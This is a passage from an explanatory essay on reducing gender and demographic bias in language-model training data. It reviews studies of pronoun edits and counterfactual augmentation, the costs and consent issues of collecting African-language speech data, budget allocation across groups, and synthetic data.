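| 1 billion parameters | Female to male | 500 | 7.1% | 0.7% | 91 |
| 7 billion parameters | Male to female | 150 | 7.7% | 0.4% | 29 |
| 7 billion parameters | Female to male | 150 | 4.5% | 0.4% | 18 |

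A typical test sentence is "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and the model has to identify which of the two people "she" refers to. Nadkarni and colleagues defined bias as the model's accuracy when the pronoun fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when it doesn't. This gap shrank in all four experiments, and it shrank more in the smaller model, which started out more biased.

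Even when the researchers repeated a stretch of training with identical text, the results varied, apparently because of how the work was divided among processors. So they ran every version three times and compared the runs on edited text with new runs on the original text. Male and female pronouns both had effects in the expected direction, so a general preference for "her" can't explain the results.

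Changing less than one token in a hundred, over a short stretch of training, was enough to reduce the models' bias about those occupations. The evidence that pretraining text causes this bias is strong, but it is less useful for working out how to build a fair model. Some of the experiments used very few test pairs, and all of them took place early in pretraining, so the effect might fade as the model trains on more ordinary text. The researchers also replaced every stereotypical pronoun in the chosen documents, including those that referred to someone other than the engineer or nurse, so their method for finding a cause is poorly suited to making a balanced corpus.

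### An improvement that mostly disappeared

Few teams can afford to repeat part of pretraining, so most studies of edited text use fine-tuning. Görge and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on versions of the Small Heap that they had corrected for gender. As well as swapping words, they deleted 13,452 sentences that their software rated as strongly stereotyping. The software used language models to flag possible stereotypes and describe their wording, such as whether a sentence generalised about a whole group, and then calculated a score for strength. It made obvious mistakes, such as giving a high score to "he's a muslim somali immigrant", which describes one person.

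The most useful part of their study is that it tested each model untouched, after fine-tuning on original Small Heap text, and after fine-tuning on the corrected text. Many earlier studies had compared only the untouched model with the one fine-tuned on corrected text, so any difference could have come from either the corrections or the extra training. The model fine-tuned on original text separates the two causes because it had a similar amount of extra training without the corrections.

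The table gives the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. RedditBias compares how well a model predicts matching sentences about different groups. BBQ tests whether a model makes stereotyped guesses when the text doesn't answer a question. HONEST counts the hurtful endings a model gives to sentences. HellaSwag tests common sense and is included to check for damage to the model.

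| Test | Ideal | Untouched | Original text | Simple swaps | Context-aware swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias | 0 | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 50% | 64.1% | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| BBQ | 0 | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| HONEST | 0 | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| HellaSwag | 100% | 60.0% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.6% |

Compared with the untouched model, the model fine-tuned on context-aware swaps scored better on all four tests of bias. But fine-tuning on the original, unbalanced text produced even better scores on three of the four. On RedditBias, for example, fine-tuning on the uncorrected text removed about three quarters of the measured bias, while fine-tuning on the corrected text removed less.

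Results for the two smaller models were mixed. On CrowS-Pairs, the corrected text did better than the original for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model but worse for Qwen3, the smallest model.

It isn't clear why ordinary text would reduce bias scores. News and encyclopedia articles may contain fewer crude remarks about women than the rest of the web. The Llama model also lost about six points on HellaSwag, so its predictions may have become less confident in general, including the stereotyped ones. In either case, a team needs to fine-tune the model on unedited text as well to know whether its edits worked.

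### Female nurses and female engineers

Görge and colleagues also wrote a simpler test, in which the edits clearly did make a difference. They gave the models 20 openings, such as "The nurse is a" or "The mechanic is a", and generated 100 endings for each. Half the jobs were stereotypically female and half male. The table shows the female share of the gendered words in the largest model's endings, calculated from the published scores.

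| Fine-tuning text | Stereotypically female jobs | Stereotypically male jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 71% | 21% |
| Original text | 60% | 20% |
| Gender-neutral text | 55% | 23% |
| Simple swaps | 85% | 64% |
| Context-aware swaps | 74% | 47% |

After fine-tuning on text with context-aware swaps, the model portrayed engineers and mechanics as men and women almost equally often. But it portrayed nurses and secretaries as women more often than after fine-tuning on the original text. One-sided augmentation should be expected to do this, since the programs had changed men into women and never the reverse. With simple swaps, which had probably made the text mostly female, the model portrayed even people in stereotypically male jobs mostly as women.

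The difference between the two columns is a better measure of the stereotype. It was 40 points after fine-tuning on the original text and 27 points after context-aware swaps, and it was also smaller with swaps in the other two models. The swaps weakened the association between gender and job, but they also made the model more likely to write about women in any job. Two-sided augmentation should avoid that shift, but Görge and colleagues didn't test it.

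The gender-neutral text came from an earlier project that replaced "he" and "she" with "they" and words like "chairman" with neutral ones. This text brought the stereotypically female jobs closest to an even split and barely affected the stereotypically male ones. Neutral wording removes some of the cues that link engineers with men, but it doesn't add examples of women engineers.

According to *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment* (2025), gender-swapped text also teaches a model unwanted associations between gender and neutral phrases. If a sentence about an engineer also mentions a rainy Tuesday, changing "he" to "she" links women with rainy Tuesdays as well as engineering.

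### Why the experiments disagree

Pronoun edits worked in pretraining but had inconsistent effects in fine-tuning, probably in part because the fine-tuning used much less text. Biderman and colleagues retrained their models on 21 billion tokens, about 1,100 times as many as the 18.7 million in Görge and colleagues' fine-tuning data, although the fine-tuning made ten passes over that data. Görge and colleagues also used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the model's existing parameters unchanged and trains a small number of new ones. This takes less compute than training all the parameters and does less damage to the model's other abilities, but it may be too weak to change what the model learned from far more text in pretraining.

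The stage of training probably matters too. Text edited during pretraining replaces text that would have taught the model a stereotype, but by fine-tuning the model has already learned it. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a similar difficulty with habits unrelated to demographic groups. Its experiments removed the 10% of fine-tuning documents judged most likely to cause a habit, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Most of the habits hardly changed, perhaps because the model had learned them at an earlier stage. But edits can come late if there are enough of them, since the Pythia models changed in the last 7% of pretraining.

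The tests also differed in how closely they matched the edits. Nadkarni and colleagues changed the pronouns in documents about certain occupations, then tested the link between pronouns and those occupations. Görge and colleagues' edits had a clear effect on their own test of occupations but not on tests of hurtful language or stereotyped guesses, which depend on much more than pronouns.

The *Diagnosing* study suggests that a close match can make up for a small amount of data. It found that about 10,000 samples of text contradicting gender stereotypes were enough, and that larger sets were not much better by its measure of stereotyping. But a narrow test can't be the whole explanation, because the Pythia models also improved on CrowS-Pairs, which is not limited to occupations.

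None of these studies varied the three factors separately. A direct test would train the same model on the same edited text, both during and after pretraining and in several quantities, and use the same narrow and broad tests each time. Until then, teams pretraining their own models have the best reasons to edit pronouns. Teams starting from someone else's model could try continued pretraining, which resumes the original training task on a smaller collection of text. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) describes this approach for BERT, an older type of model that fills in missing words. The training text consisted of news sentences that mention any of 60 occupations, plus a gender-swapped copy of each.

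### Adding context to the swaps

Training on swapped sentences can also make a model worse at ordinary language. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, attribute this to the sentences being too simple and too different from the text the model originally learned from. They swapped the gendered words in a collection of news commentary, then used a larger language model to rephrase each sentence with more context.

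They then removed the sentences that the model they wanted to fine-tune found hardest to interpret. For each new sentence *x*, they generated several rewordings and sorted them into *n* groups, *C*₁ to *Cₙ*, so that all the rewordings in a group meant the same thing. The uncertainty of the sentence was approximately

−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*Cⱼ* | *x*),

where *p*(*Cⱼ* | *x*) is the total probability of the rewordings in group *j*. The value is 0 if all the probability falls on a single meaning and rises as it spreads over more of them. The researchers deleted the 30% of sentences with the highest values.

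The table shows two of their results. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a stereotype above its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage of cases in which it ranks a meaningful continuation above a meaningless one, so higher is better.

| Version | BERT, stereotypes | BERT, language | GPT-2, stereotypes | GPT-2, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
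| Untouched | 60.0 | 79.9 | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| Swaps | 58.6 | 68.4 | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| Swaps with context | 57.8 | 78.7 | 56.1 | 75.3 |

Adding context prevented most of the damage to the models' language. It reduced stereotyping by only about one point more than plain swaps did, and on CrowS-Pairs, plain swaps worked slightly better for GPT-2. The method therefore looks more useful for protecting fluency than for removing bias.

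The study doesn't include a model fine-tuned on the same news commentary without any swaps. In Görge and colleagues' experiments, most of the apparent progress disappeared under that comparison. Some of the 7-point fall in GPT-2's stereotype score could therefore come from fine-tuning on news commentary, whether or not it contains swaps. Having the larger model rephrase the unswapped sentences would also help show how much of the fluency comes from its prose and how much from better swaps.

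Parihar and colleagues acknowledge that their filter, which deletes the most uncertain sentences, may remove valuable complex examples. For example, a small model may be uncertain about a detailed description of a female mechanic because its training data contained so few of them.

### Experience that nobody wrote down

A swapped sentence contains only what someone wrote about a member of another group, even if its grammar is correct. Raising Buddhism to a fifth of the religious mentions in the Small Heap by swapping would require relabeling about 5,100 mentions of other religions, most of them Christian. About 93% of the text that appeared to be about Buddhists would then describe other people's services, schools and holidays. The Demographic Representation score for religion would improve, but a model trained on the swapped text would be less accurate about Buddhism than one trained on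 the original.

Amazon's recruiting tool shows the same problem with outcomes. When training data have labels, augmentation gives each copy the label of the original. The team could have taken the CV of a man Amazon had hired, changed "men's chess club" to "women's chess club" and kept the record of his success. With enough of these copies, the tool would probably have stopped marking down the word "women's". But the invented women would have had men's careers and colleges, and would have described their work with the verbs men use. A real woman who wrote about herself differently could still have scored low.

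Copying the label also assumes that a woman with this CV would have done exactly as well at Amazon as the man did. That may be a fair assumption, and it is close to the moral principle behind experiments with matching CVs, but it adds no evidence about the women Amazon turned down.

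## Collecting new data and paying for it

Rewriting existing text doesn't add new experiences, so a team that needs more first-hand accounts has to ask people for them, and usually has to pay. Much of the published evidence on what this costs comes from recordings of African languages. Many of these languages are mostly spoken, so web crawlers find little text in them.

African Next Voices is one of the largest projects. According to a BBC report in Africanews (2025), its researchers recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa over two years, with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. That is about $244 per hour of speech and $122,000 per language. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025), which describes the South African part of the project, also acknowledges a gift from Meta but doesn't give its size, so the actual costs are higher.

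### Prices for each part of the work

*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Kenyan team collected about 3,000 hours of speech from some 4,700 speakers of Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. The team published what it paid for most steps. For comparison, *NaijaS2ST* (2026) covers speech translation for Nigerian languages, *AfriSwitch* (2026) covers African speakers who switch between languages, and *STT4SG-350* (2023) covers Swiss German.

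| Work | Price | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a prompt for speakers to answer | $0.08 (text) or $0.12 (picture) | Kenya |
| Writing or translating a sentence for speakers to read | $0.08 | Kenya |
| Translating a sentence | $0.50 | Nigeria |
| Recruiting a speaker who completes an hour | about $5 | Kenya (some languages) |
| Speaking, per accepted hour of recordings | $16 | Kenya |
| Reading about 250 sentences aloud | $15 | Nigeria |
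| Speaking, per hour of recordings | 73 Swiss francs | Switzerland |
| Transcribing, per hour | $38 | Kenya |
| Transcribing, per hour | $10–50 | *AfriSwitch* |
| Reviewing transcripts, per hour of review | $27 | Kenya |

Speakers account for a small part of the cost of recording read speech. In Nigeria, translating a sentence cost about eight times as much as having one person read it aloud. The translations cost more than $11,000, while paying 250 speakers $15 each would cost $3,750. In Kenya, a usable hour of read speech takes 800 to 1,000 sentences. If a team has to write or translate all of them, the text costs $64 to $80, four or five times what the speaker earns.

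Recording an hour of speech can take more than an hour of work, so the price per recorded hour can be higher than the speaker's hourly wage. The Swiss team allowed four hours of work, at 27.50 francs an hour, for every 1.5 hours of recordings. If the Kenyan speakers needed as long, their $16 per recorded hour came to about $6 per hour of work.

The difference is much larger for transcription. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025) reports how long ten people in a project based in Mali took to correct machine-made transcripts of Bambara, one of the country's main languages. Three people working under observation needed about 30 hours for each hour of speech. The team needed about 36 hours when working at home, with power cuts and poor internet connections. Professionals typically take three to six hours to transcribe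 an hour of English, and customers in the United States pay $90 to $180 for each hour of audio. At a wage of $5 an hour, a Bambara transcript would therefore cost about as much as an American one.

Transcribing Bambara takes so long largely because few people are used to writing it. Malian schools teach in French, and students have few chances to study Bambara formally before university. All nine transcribers who answered a survey had degrees, but six had studied written Bambara for less than three years.

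Wanzare and colleagues don't specify whether they paid $38 per hour of audio or per hour of work. If they paid per hour of audio and each one took ten hours to transcribe, the transcriber earned $3.80 an hour, or only $1.27 at the Bambara pace. A team that wants to pay fairly should time the work before setting the rate.

Because transcription is slow, projects often record far more speech than they transcribe. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* describes a collection of over 11,000 hours in 21 African languages, of which people have transcribed about 1,250 hours. The Kenyan team had transcribed only 60% of its spontaneous Dholuo recordings.

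Having people read prepared sentences avoids the problem, since the transcript already exists. But read speech is a poor substitute for conversation. Marivate and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, on an older South African collection of read speech. It got 14% of words wrong on similar recordings and 71% wrong on the new collection, which includes spontaneous speech. A model fine-tuned on the new collection got 24% wrong on similar recordings and 29% wrong on the older kind. The collections also differ in subjects and recording conditions, so spontaneity may not explain the whole gap.

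### Reaching people who are hard to recruit

Paying speakers doesn't guarantee a balanced group. The Kenyan team wanted equal numbers of men and women and at least 15% of speakers from each of five age brackets. It recruited through respected local figures, who knew whom to invite. Even so, 41% of the speakers were women and 48% were men, and the team had no recorded gender for the rest. People over 40 made up about 9% of the speakers whose age the team knew. The target was at least 45%.

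The recording app crashed often in the early stages, used a lot of mobile data and didn't work reliably on older, cheaper phones. Many people were uncomfortable giving the identity and phone numbers that the team needed to pay them. In South Africa, where the team recruited partly through online campaigns and universities, three of the seven languages have no recordings from anyone aged 60 or over.

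New data can have the same gaps as the web. The Kenyan team set aside 40% of its recordings for agriculture and food, but more than half of its speakers were students or unemployed, and 64% had a tertiary education. A speech recogniser trained on these recordings may be less accurate for older farmers with little schooling, who may need it most.

A team can spend more to reach people missing from its data, for example by lending them phones or sending someone to record them at home. A simpler option is to raise the pay, as the Swiss team did in the last three weeks of its second phase, when it went from about 110 to 200 francs a person to attract as many speakers as it could. When a team spends more to reach some groups, their data costs more than other groups' data, which matters when the team divides its budget.

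### Experts, lawyers and upkeep

Published price lists omit much of the work. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. One had offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label radiology images and still had trouble hiring them.

Some curators who hired workers through outside firms couldn't check how fair the arrangement was. One firm treated workers' pay as confidential. Others wouldn't disclose who the workers were, so the curators couldn't tell whether people from the relevant groups had done the labelling. In some countries, it may be illegal to ask for this information.

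Legal problems can waste all the money a team has spent. One curator worked on a clinical dataset before learning that French privacy law ruled out its release. Another spent two years downloading documents by hand because the sites did not allow automated collection. These cases are a good reason to pay for legal advice before collecting anything.

Costs continue after release. To avoid copyright trouble, some curators publish links to images instead of the images themselves. As the links break, a dataset that was balanced at first can become unbalanced, and the curator has to find replacements with the same mixture of people and places. One interviewee said that no university or company wants to spend millions more each year on maintenance.

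Most of the interviewees worked in North America or Europe, and the study doesn't give itemised budgets, so it is more useful for identifying expenses than for estimating them.

Grant records give total funding, which often covers other work as well as data. Among the Gates Foundation's records, *Makerere University College of Computing and Information Sciences* (2024) lists $249,400 over 18 months for a speech benchmark and guidelines. *Mozilla Foundation* (2020) lists about $3.3 million over 52 months for collecting African voice data, developing models and building them into farming and finance apps. *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) lists about $5 million over 40 months for African language models and tools. None of these totals can be divided by hours of speech to give a price for data.

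### What pretraining text would cost

These projects collected speech for fine-tuning and testing. Pretraining requires far more material, and developers have mostly taken it from the web without paying the people who wrote it. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates the cost of paying people to write that much text from scratch.

They assumed that a person writes 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The rest is simple arithmetic:

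30 × 60 = 1,800 words an hour

$3.85 / 1,800 ≈ $0.00214 a word

At $2.14 per thousand words, a trillion words would cost $2.14 billion. GPT-3's training text, at roughly 95 billion words, would have cost about $200 million.

Kandpal and Raffel compared such figures with the estimated cost of training 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, counting hardware, energy and sometimes staff. In every case, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. For three of the ten companies they examined, the text for a recent model would have cost more than the company's annual revenue.

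The assumptions deliberately keep the estimate low. Thirty words a minute is a typing speed that leaves no time for thought or research. At this rate, the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing, or $0.80 a word.

The estimate is high in another respect, because it prices the text as if nobody had written it yet. People write reviews and forum posts for their own reasons, and many would probably license them for less than the cost of writing them again. The ratios also depend on the cost of training, so a company that spends less on training appears to owe its writers more in relative terms. The calculation is better suited to pricing new text than to working out what companies owe for existing text.

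Suppose a team wants 100 million new words in a neglected language, about a thousandth of GPT-3's training text. The middle row assumes 20 words per sentence.

| Basis for the price | Per word | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Typing without pause at the median minimum wage | $0.002 | $214,000 |
| Nigerian translators' rate | $0.025 | $2.5 million |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | $0.80 | $80 million |

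A wealthy company could afford the middle figure. Kandpal and Raffel cite estimates of tens of millions of dollars for training GPT-4. At African Next Voices' average cost per language, $10 million would pay for recordings in about 80 more languages. For fine-tuning, the data can cost more than the computing. Marivate and colleagues trained their models on a single machine with two graphics processors, while the recordings for one language cost over $100,000 on average.

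Kandpal and Raffel think companies should pay the people whose writing they use, and they consider two objections. The first is that a model learns from text much as a person does, and a software engineer who earns a promotion by applying what she read in a blog post doesn't owe the blogger anything. The second is that compulsory payment would leave only the richest companies able to train models. To reduce the initial cost, they suggest royalties, which would give contributors a share of whatever the model later earned. But royalties would bring little money to a small language community if few paying customers used its language.

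### Dividing a budget among groups

An extra hour of recordings helps some groups more than others. Marivate and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on different amounts of speech in each language and measured the percentage of words it got wrong.

| Language | 50 hours | 150 hours | 250 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| isiXhosa | 39.6 | 26.1 | 24.2 |
| isiZulu | 31.7 | 23.0 | 22.8 |
| Xitsonga | 24.6 | 17.4 | 12.7 |
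| Tshivenda | 17.6 | 13.9 | 14.0 |

At $244 an hour, each extra 100 hours costs $24,400. The step from 150 to 250 hours reduced errors by almost five percentage points in Xitsonga, by about two in isiXhosa and not at all in Tshivenda. With hindsight, the money for the last 100 hours of Tshivenda would have been better spent elsewhere. (The researchers went through each set of recordings once, so the models with more data also had more training.)

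Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022) turned this reasoning into a method in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*. A team starts with a budget and, for each group, the price of an example and a learning curve showing how performance improves with more data. It also decides how much weight to give each group's performance. The best purchase maximizes the total weighted performance within the budget.

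Their example is a model that detects deforestation in satellite images of four countries. The budget is 1,000. Labelling an image costs 2 in country 3 and 1 in the others. Images from one country also help a little in the rest, so performance in country 1 is

√(*n*₁ + 0.3(*n*₂ + *n*₃ + *n*₄)),

where *n*₁ is the number of images from country 1, and so on. Countries 3 and 4 follow the same pattern. In country 2, each local image counts for only 0.5, so the model learns more slowly there. With 200 images from every country, for example, performance in country 1 is √(200 + 0.3 × 600) = √380, or about 19.5.

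| Strategy | Images from countries 1, 2, 3, 4 | Performance in countries 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 19.5, 16.7, 19.5, 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Proportional to land area | 222, 222, 222, 111 | 19.7, 16.7, 19.7, 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Equal performance | 133, 467, 133, 133 | 18.8, 18.8, 18.8, 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest average | 500, 0, 0, 500 | 25.5, 17.3, 17.3, 25.5 | 21.4 |

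The team gets the highest average score by buying no images in country 2, where each image improves the model less, or in country 3, where images cost more. Country 2 still scores higher than it would if the team bought equal numbers of images in each country, because the team can afford 1,000 images instead of 800 and some of what the model learns from images elsewhere also helps there. Country 3's score falls from 19.5 to 17.3.

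Cai and colleagues call the last strategy optimal, but it optimizes only the average. Aiming for equal performance raises the lowest score to 18.8, so it better suits a team that cares most about the worst-performing country. Using equal numbers leaves country 2 with only 16.7, though it sounds fair.

A team rarely knows the learning curves in advance. Cai and colleagues propose a greedy method, which means choosing the best next step without planning further ahead. The team buys a small batch of data from each group, trains the model and measures how much each group's performance is improving. It spends the next part of the budget on the group whose data should bring the largest weighted gain per dollar, then measures again. Cai and colleagues prove that this finds the best division of the budget if returns diminish and one group's data don't change how much another group's data help. In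 random tests where the second condition failed, the method still came very close to the best division when each purchase was small.

They also tried it on simulated genetic data, predicting who would develop a disease so that doctors could treat people with a risk above 5%. The researchers simulated 200,000 people of European descent and 200,000 of African descent and trained a separate model for each group. They could buy data on 5,000 pairs of people, each with one person who would develop the disease and one who wouldn't, and had to start with 500 pairs from each group. They measured performance by the average benefit of the treatment decisions minus their cost.

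| Group | Performance with 500 pairs | Performance with 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| African descent | 1.69 | 2.31 |
| European descent | 0.16 | 0.45 |

The model worked better for people of African ancestry because the researchers chose genetic variants that were more common among them. Real studies have the opposite imbalance, since 78% of their participants are of European ancestry and 2% are of African ancestry.

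Always buying data for the worse-performing group meant spending the rest of the budget on data from people of European descent, for very little gain. Buying in proportion to the US population also gave up large improvements for the African group in return for small ones for the European group. The greedy method came close to the best possible result across a wide range of weights. When the researchers weighted performance by population, the greedy method did better than proportional buying both overall and for the African group.

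Aiming for equal performance helped the worst-off country in the deforestation example but wasted money in the genetic one. Whether it helps depends on how much the worst-off group's performance improves with more data, which a team can learn only by buying some and measuring the change.

The method has a serious drawback for neglected groups, whose data often cost more because of that neglect. Few people had the chance to learn to write Bambara, for example. A team that always buys the largest gain per dollar will tend to pass these groups over for the same reason earlier developers did. A company that weights groups by their number of customers will also spend little on small ones. One curator told Zhao and colleagues about clients who saw no reason to care about the last 1% of their customers. A team can prevent this by giving such groups more weight, or by setting a minimum standard for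 each group and using the greedy method only for the remaining money.

### Consent and control of the data

Paying people for their recordings doesn't settle how the recordings may be used later. The Kenyan team explained the project to its speakers and asked for their consent before letting them use the app. It used phone and identity numbers only for payments and stored the recordings under anonymous codes. But a voice can identify a speaker even without a name, and speakers who change their minds can't easily have the influence of their recordings removed from a model already trained on them.

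Using existing recordings avoids the cost of finding speakers, but it gives them less say. *AfriSwitch* drew on YouTube videos and podcasts with permissive licences. The researchers removed the links to the originals so that nobody could trace the speakers, but this also makes it harder for the speakers to discover that their words are in the dataset or to ask for credit.

The Kenyan and South African teams both chose the Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone use the recordings for any purpose, including commercial products, as long as they credit the source. Both teams also published statements against harmful uses, such as surveillance or voice cloning. The licence forbids adding further legal restrictions, so these statements probably do not bind anyone.

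Marivate and colleagues acknowledge that an open licence can weaken a community's control over its material, and they describe two alternatives. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License sets different terms for users in Africa or other developing countries and for users elsewhere, who may have to share benefits. The Esethu licence puts licensing income into more data and local jobs. So far there is little evidence of how well such terms work at scale. In the comparison by Marivate and colleagues, the Esethu dataset has nine hours of speech from eight people, while their own dataset has 3,000 hours from more than 2,300 people.

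Maseno University in Kenya is working with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, on a licence that Dholuo speakers help to write. Google's African partners keep ownership of the WAXAL collection, according to TNX Africa, a news site. Because the collection is open-access, though, ownership may not give them much control over who uses it.

Indigenous peoples have gone further in asserting a collective right to decide how their data are used. The CARE principles for Indigenous data, published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings that speakers contributed. It keeps the data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, so outsiders need permission to use the data, and their use should benefit Māori people.

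If 800 Maasai speakers agree to record their voices, the resulting software can transcribe the speech of every other Maasai speaker, including those who would have refused. The contributors' individual consent doesn't cover those other speakers, so some collective body has to speak for them. Choosing that body is difficult because elders, elected officials and young people may want different things.

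Jo and Gebru proposed in 2020 that dataset builders should learn from archives, which have much longer experience deciding what to collect. An archive usually has a written mission and trained staff who make these decisions. Some communities run their own archives, so they can choose how to describe themselves. Machine-learning researchers often don't know that such guidance exists. One of Zhao and colleagues' interviewees had already built a fair dataset but could not remember coming across explicit guidelines for it.

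### When inclusion harms the people included

Some critics doubt that neglected groups should want to be in these datasets. Recording is work, and the profit may go to someone else. Maseno University observes that communities that have long been exploited may see little reason to give data to foreign technology companies for free. One of Zhao and colleagues' interviewees described cheap data collection as "a particular kind of colonial impulse". The finished software can also be used against the people who supplied the data. Once a program can transcribe Somali, for example, the police can monitor Somali phone calls much more easily.

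One reply is that exclusion also does harm. Kelebogile Mosime, who farms vegetables in Rustenburg in South Africa, told the BBC that she uses an app in Setswana to diagnose sick plants and choose insect controls. Pelonomi Moiloa, who runs the South African company Lelapa AI, said that people who don't speak English can miss out on health care, banking and government support. Both have reasons to favour the technology, and Moiloa sells it. Still, Whisper's transcriptions of Setswana contained so many invented words that its error rate was 223%. Marivate and colleagues reduced this to 13% by fine-tuning the model.

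Open data can also help local developers. Researchers in poorer countries are often the least able to pay for restricted datasets, so a licence meant to keep out foreign companies can exclude these researchers too. A company like Lelapa AI, which Marivate helped to found, could build on free recordings. But large foreign companies can use the same recordings, and they have much more computing power and many more customers.

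These replies don't address the concern about surveillance. A payment of $16 doesn't compensate someone for being easier to monitor, and a licence won't stop a government that ignores it. Whether the benefits are worth the risk depends on the country and the group, and outsiders are badly placed to judge. A project should therefore give the community a chance to refuse before most of the money is spent, which means paying for meetings that may end in refusal. Funders who measure a project only by the hours of speech it collects will see those meetings as waste.

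### What money cannot buy

Money cannot recover outcomes that never happened, such as the work that the women Amazon rejected would have done there. The company could have hired some applicants whom its recruiters would normally turn down and followed their careers. But this would have taken years as well as money for salaries, and the results would have described the people hired under the new policy, not the women already rejected. In medicine or criminal justice, it may be wrong to create the missing outcomes, for example by withholding a treatment to see who gets worse.

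Money also can't quickly increase the number of people who can write a language. Diarra and colleagues estimate that roughly 3,000 of the world's more than 7,000 languages have an established writing system. In many of these, only a handful of people write fluently. The Bambara project recorded 612 hours of speech. Its ten transcribers corrected 53.6 hours in 25 working days, so the whole collection would take them about 285 working days. At 120 words a minute, it would contain about 4.4 million words, while GPT-3's developers had more than 20,000 times as many. Higher pay would attract more of the people who can already write Bambara, but training others takes years.

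Writing new text would be faster but still too slow. If a language had 500 fluent writers and a funder employed them all to write 1,000 words a day each, 220 days a year, they would produce 110 million words a year and need about 860 years to match GPT-3's training text. A team working in such a language can instead translate or generate text by machine, rely on what a model has learned from other languages, or build a narrower system. Speech recognition for farming advice, for instance, may need only a few hundred hours of recordings.

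## Using synthetic data to fill gaps

If too few people can write or record the data a team needs, the team can generate it with a model. It can prompt a language model to write new text, machine-translate text from a language that has plenty of it, or fit a statistical model to real records and draw new ones from it. Such synthetic data costs very little, and a team can generate as much as it likes about any group, but it is hard to know whether any of it is true of that group.

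### Prompting a model to write

Some of the best evidence for prompting comes from speech recognition. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) had commercial language models write short sentences on 34 themes in ten languages. Linguists rated how natural the sentences were on a scale from 1 to 7. In eight of the ten languages, the best model's sentences averaged above 5. For Hausa, Chichewa and Dholuo, the team then used a speech synthesiser to read the sentences aloud and fine-tuned a speech recogniser on the audio.

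Hausa has about 50 million native speakers and, unusually for an African language, more than 500 hours of human recordings. This allowed DeRenzi and colleagues to test whether synthetic speech can replace human recordings. A speech recogniser trained on 250 hours of each did about as well as one trained on 500 hours of human recordings. The team estimates that human recordings cost $100 to $150 an hour or more and synthetic ones less than 1% of that, excluding set-up costs for both. Replacing 250 hours would therefore save roughly $25,000 at the lower price. However, human recordings beyond the first 100 hours improved the recogniser only slightly, so the synthetic speech had only a small gain to match.

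The other two languages are closer to the usual situation. Chichewa had 34 hours of human speech, and adding twice as much synthetic speech cut the error rate by about 6.5% of its previous value. Dholuo had 19 hours, and an equal amount of synthetic speech helped on some test recordings but not on others.

The method worked worst for Kanuri and Kinande, which needed it most because they have the least recorded text of the ten languages. Both scored below 4 for naturalness. Of the ten native speakers who rated Kanuri sentences, two gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an average of at least 6.6, while seven gave it 1.4 or less. The lead reviewer explained that GPT-4o had written good Hausa instead of Kanuri. Fine-tuning the model on 5,000 pairs of Kanuri and English sentences lowered its ratings.

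Quantity can be deceptive too. Of 700,000 Chichewa sentences that one model wrote, only 37% were different from one another.

### Translating from English

Translation can supply far more text than prompting for short sentences. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025), researchers split English web documents into sentences, translated each sentence by machine, joined the translations back into documents and pretrained a model on the result. The source text contained 100 billion tokens. At three words for every four tokens, 500 people each writing 1,000 words a day, 220 days a year, would need almost 700 years to produce that much in one language.

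The researchers hypothesize that the useful patterns in good English text survive imperfect translation. This is plausible for arithmetic or chemistry, which don't depend much on the language. Translation can also provide labelled examples for fine-tuning. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) translated 100,000 English reviews marked as positive or negative, along with a collection of posts marked as hateful, rough or clean.

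Text translated from English still covers only what English speakers chose to write about. A Hausa corpus made this way might explain American tax forms well but hardly mention Hausa weddings. Translated labels also reflect the judgements of the people who assigned them, so a model trained to detect hate speech from translated posts would recognise English insults and miss local ones.

Software that translates one sentence at a time can also get gender wrong. "The doctor was tired" doesn't give the doctor's gender, but a Spanish translation has to use either *el médico* or *la médica*. If the clue is in the next sentence, the software doesn't have it and will tend to use the form that was more common in its training data. Translation software also needs examples to learn from, so it is usually worst for languages with little text, which need it most. A team can test whether translated text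 helps by training two small models, one with it and one without, and comparing them on questions that native speakers wrote.

### Generating patient records

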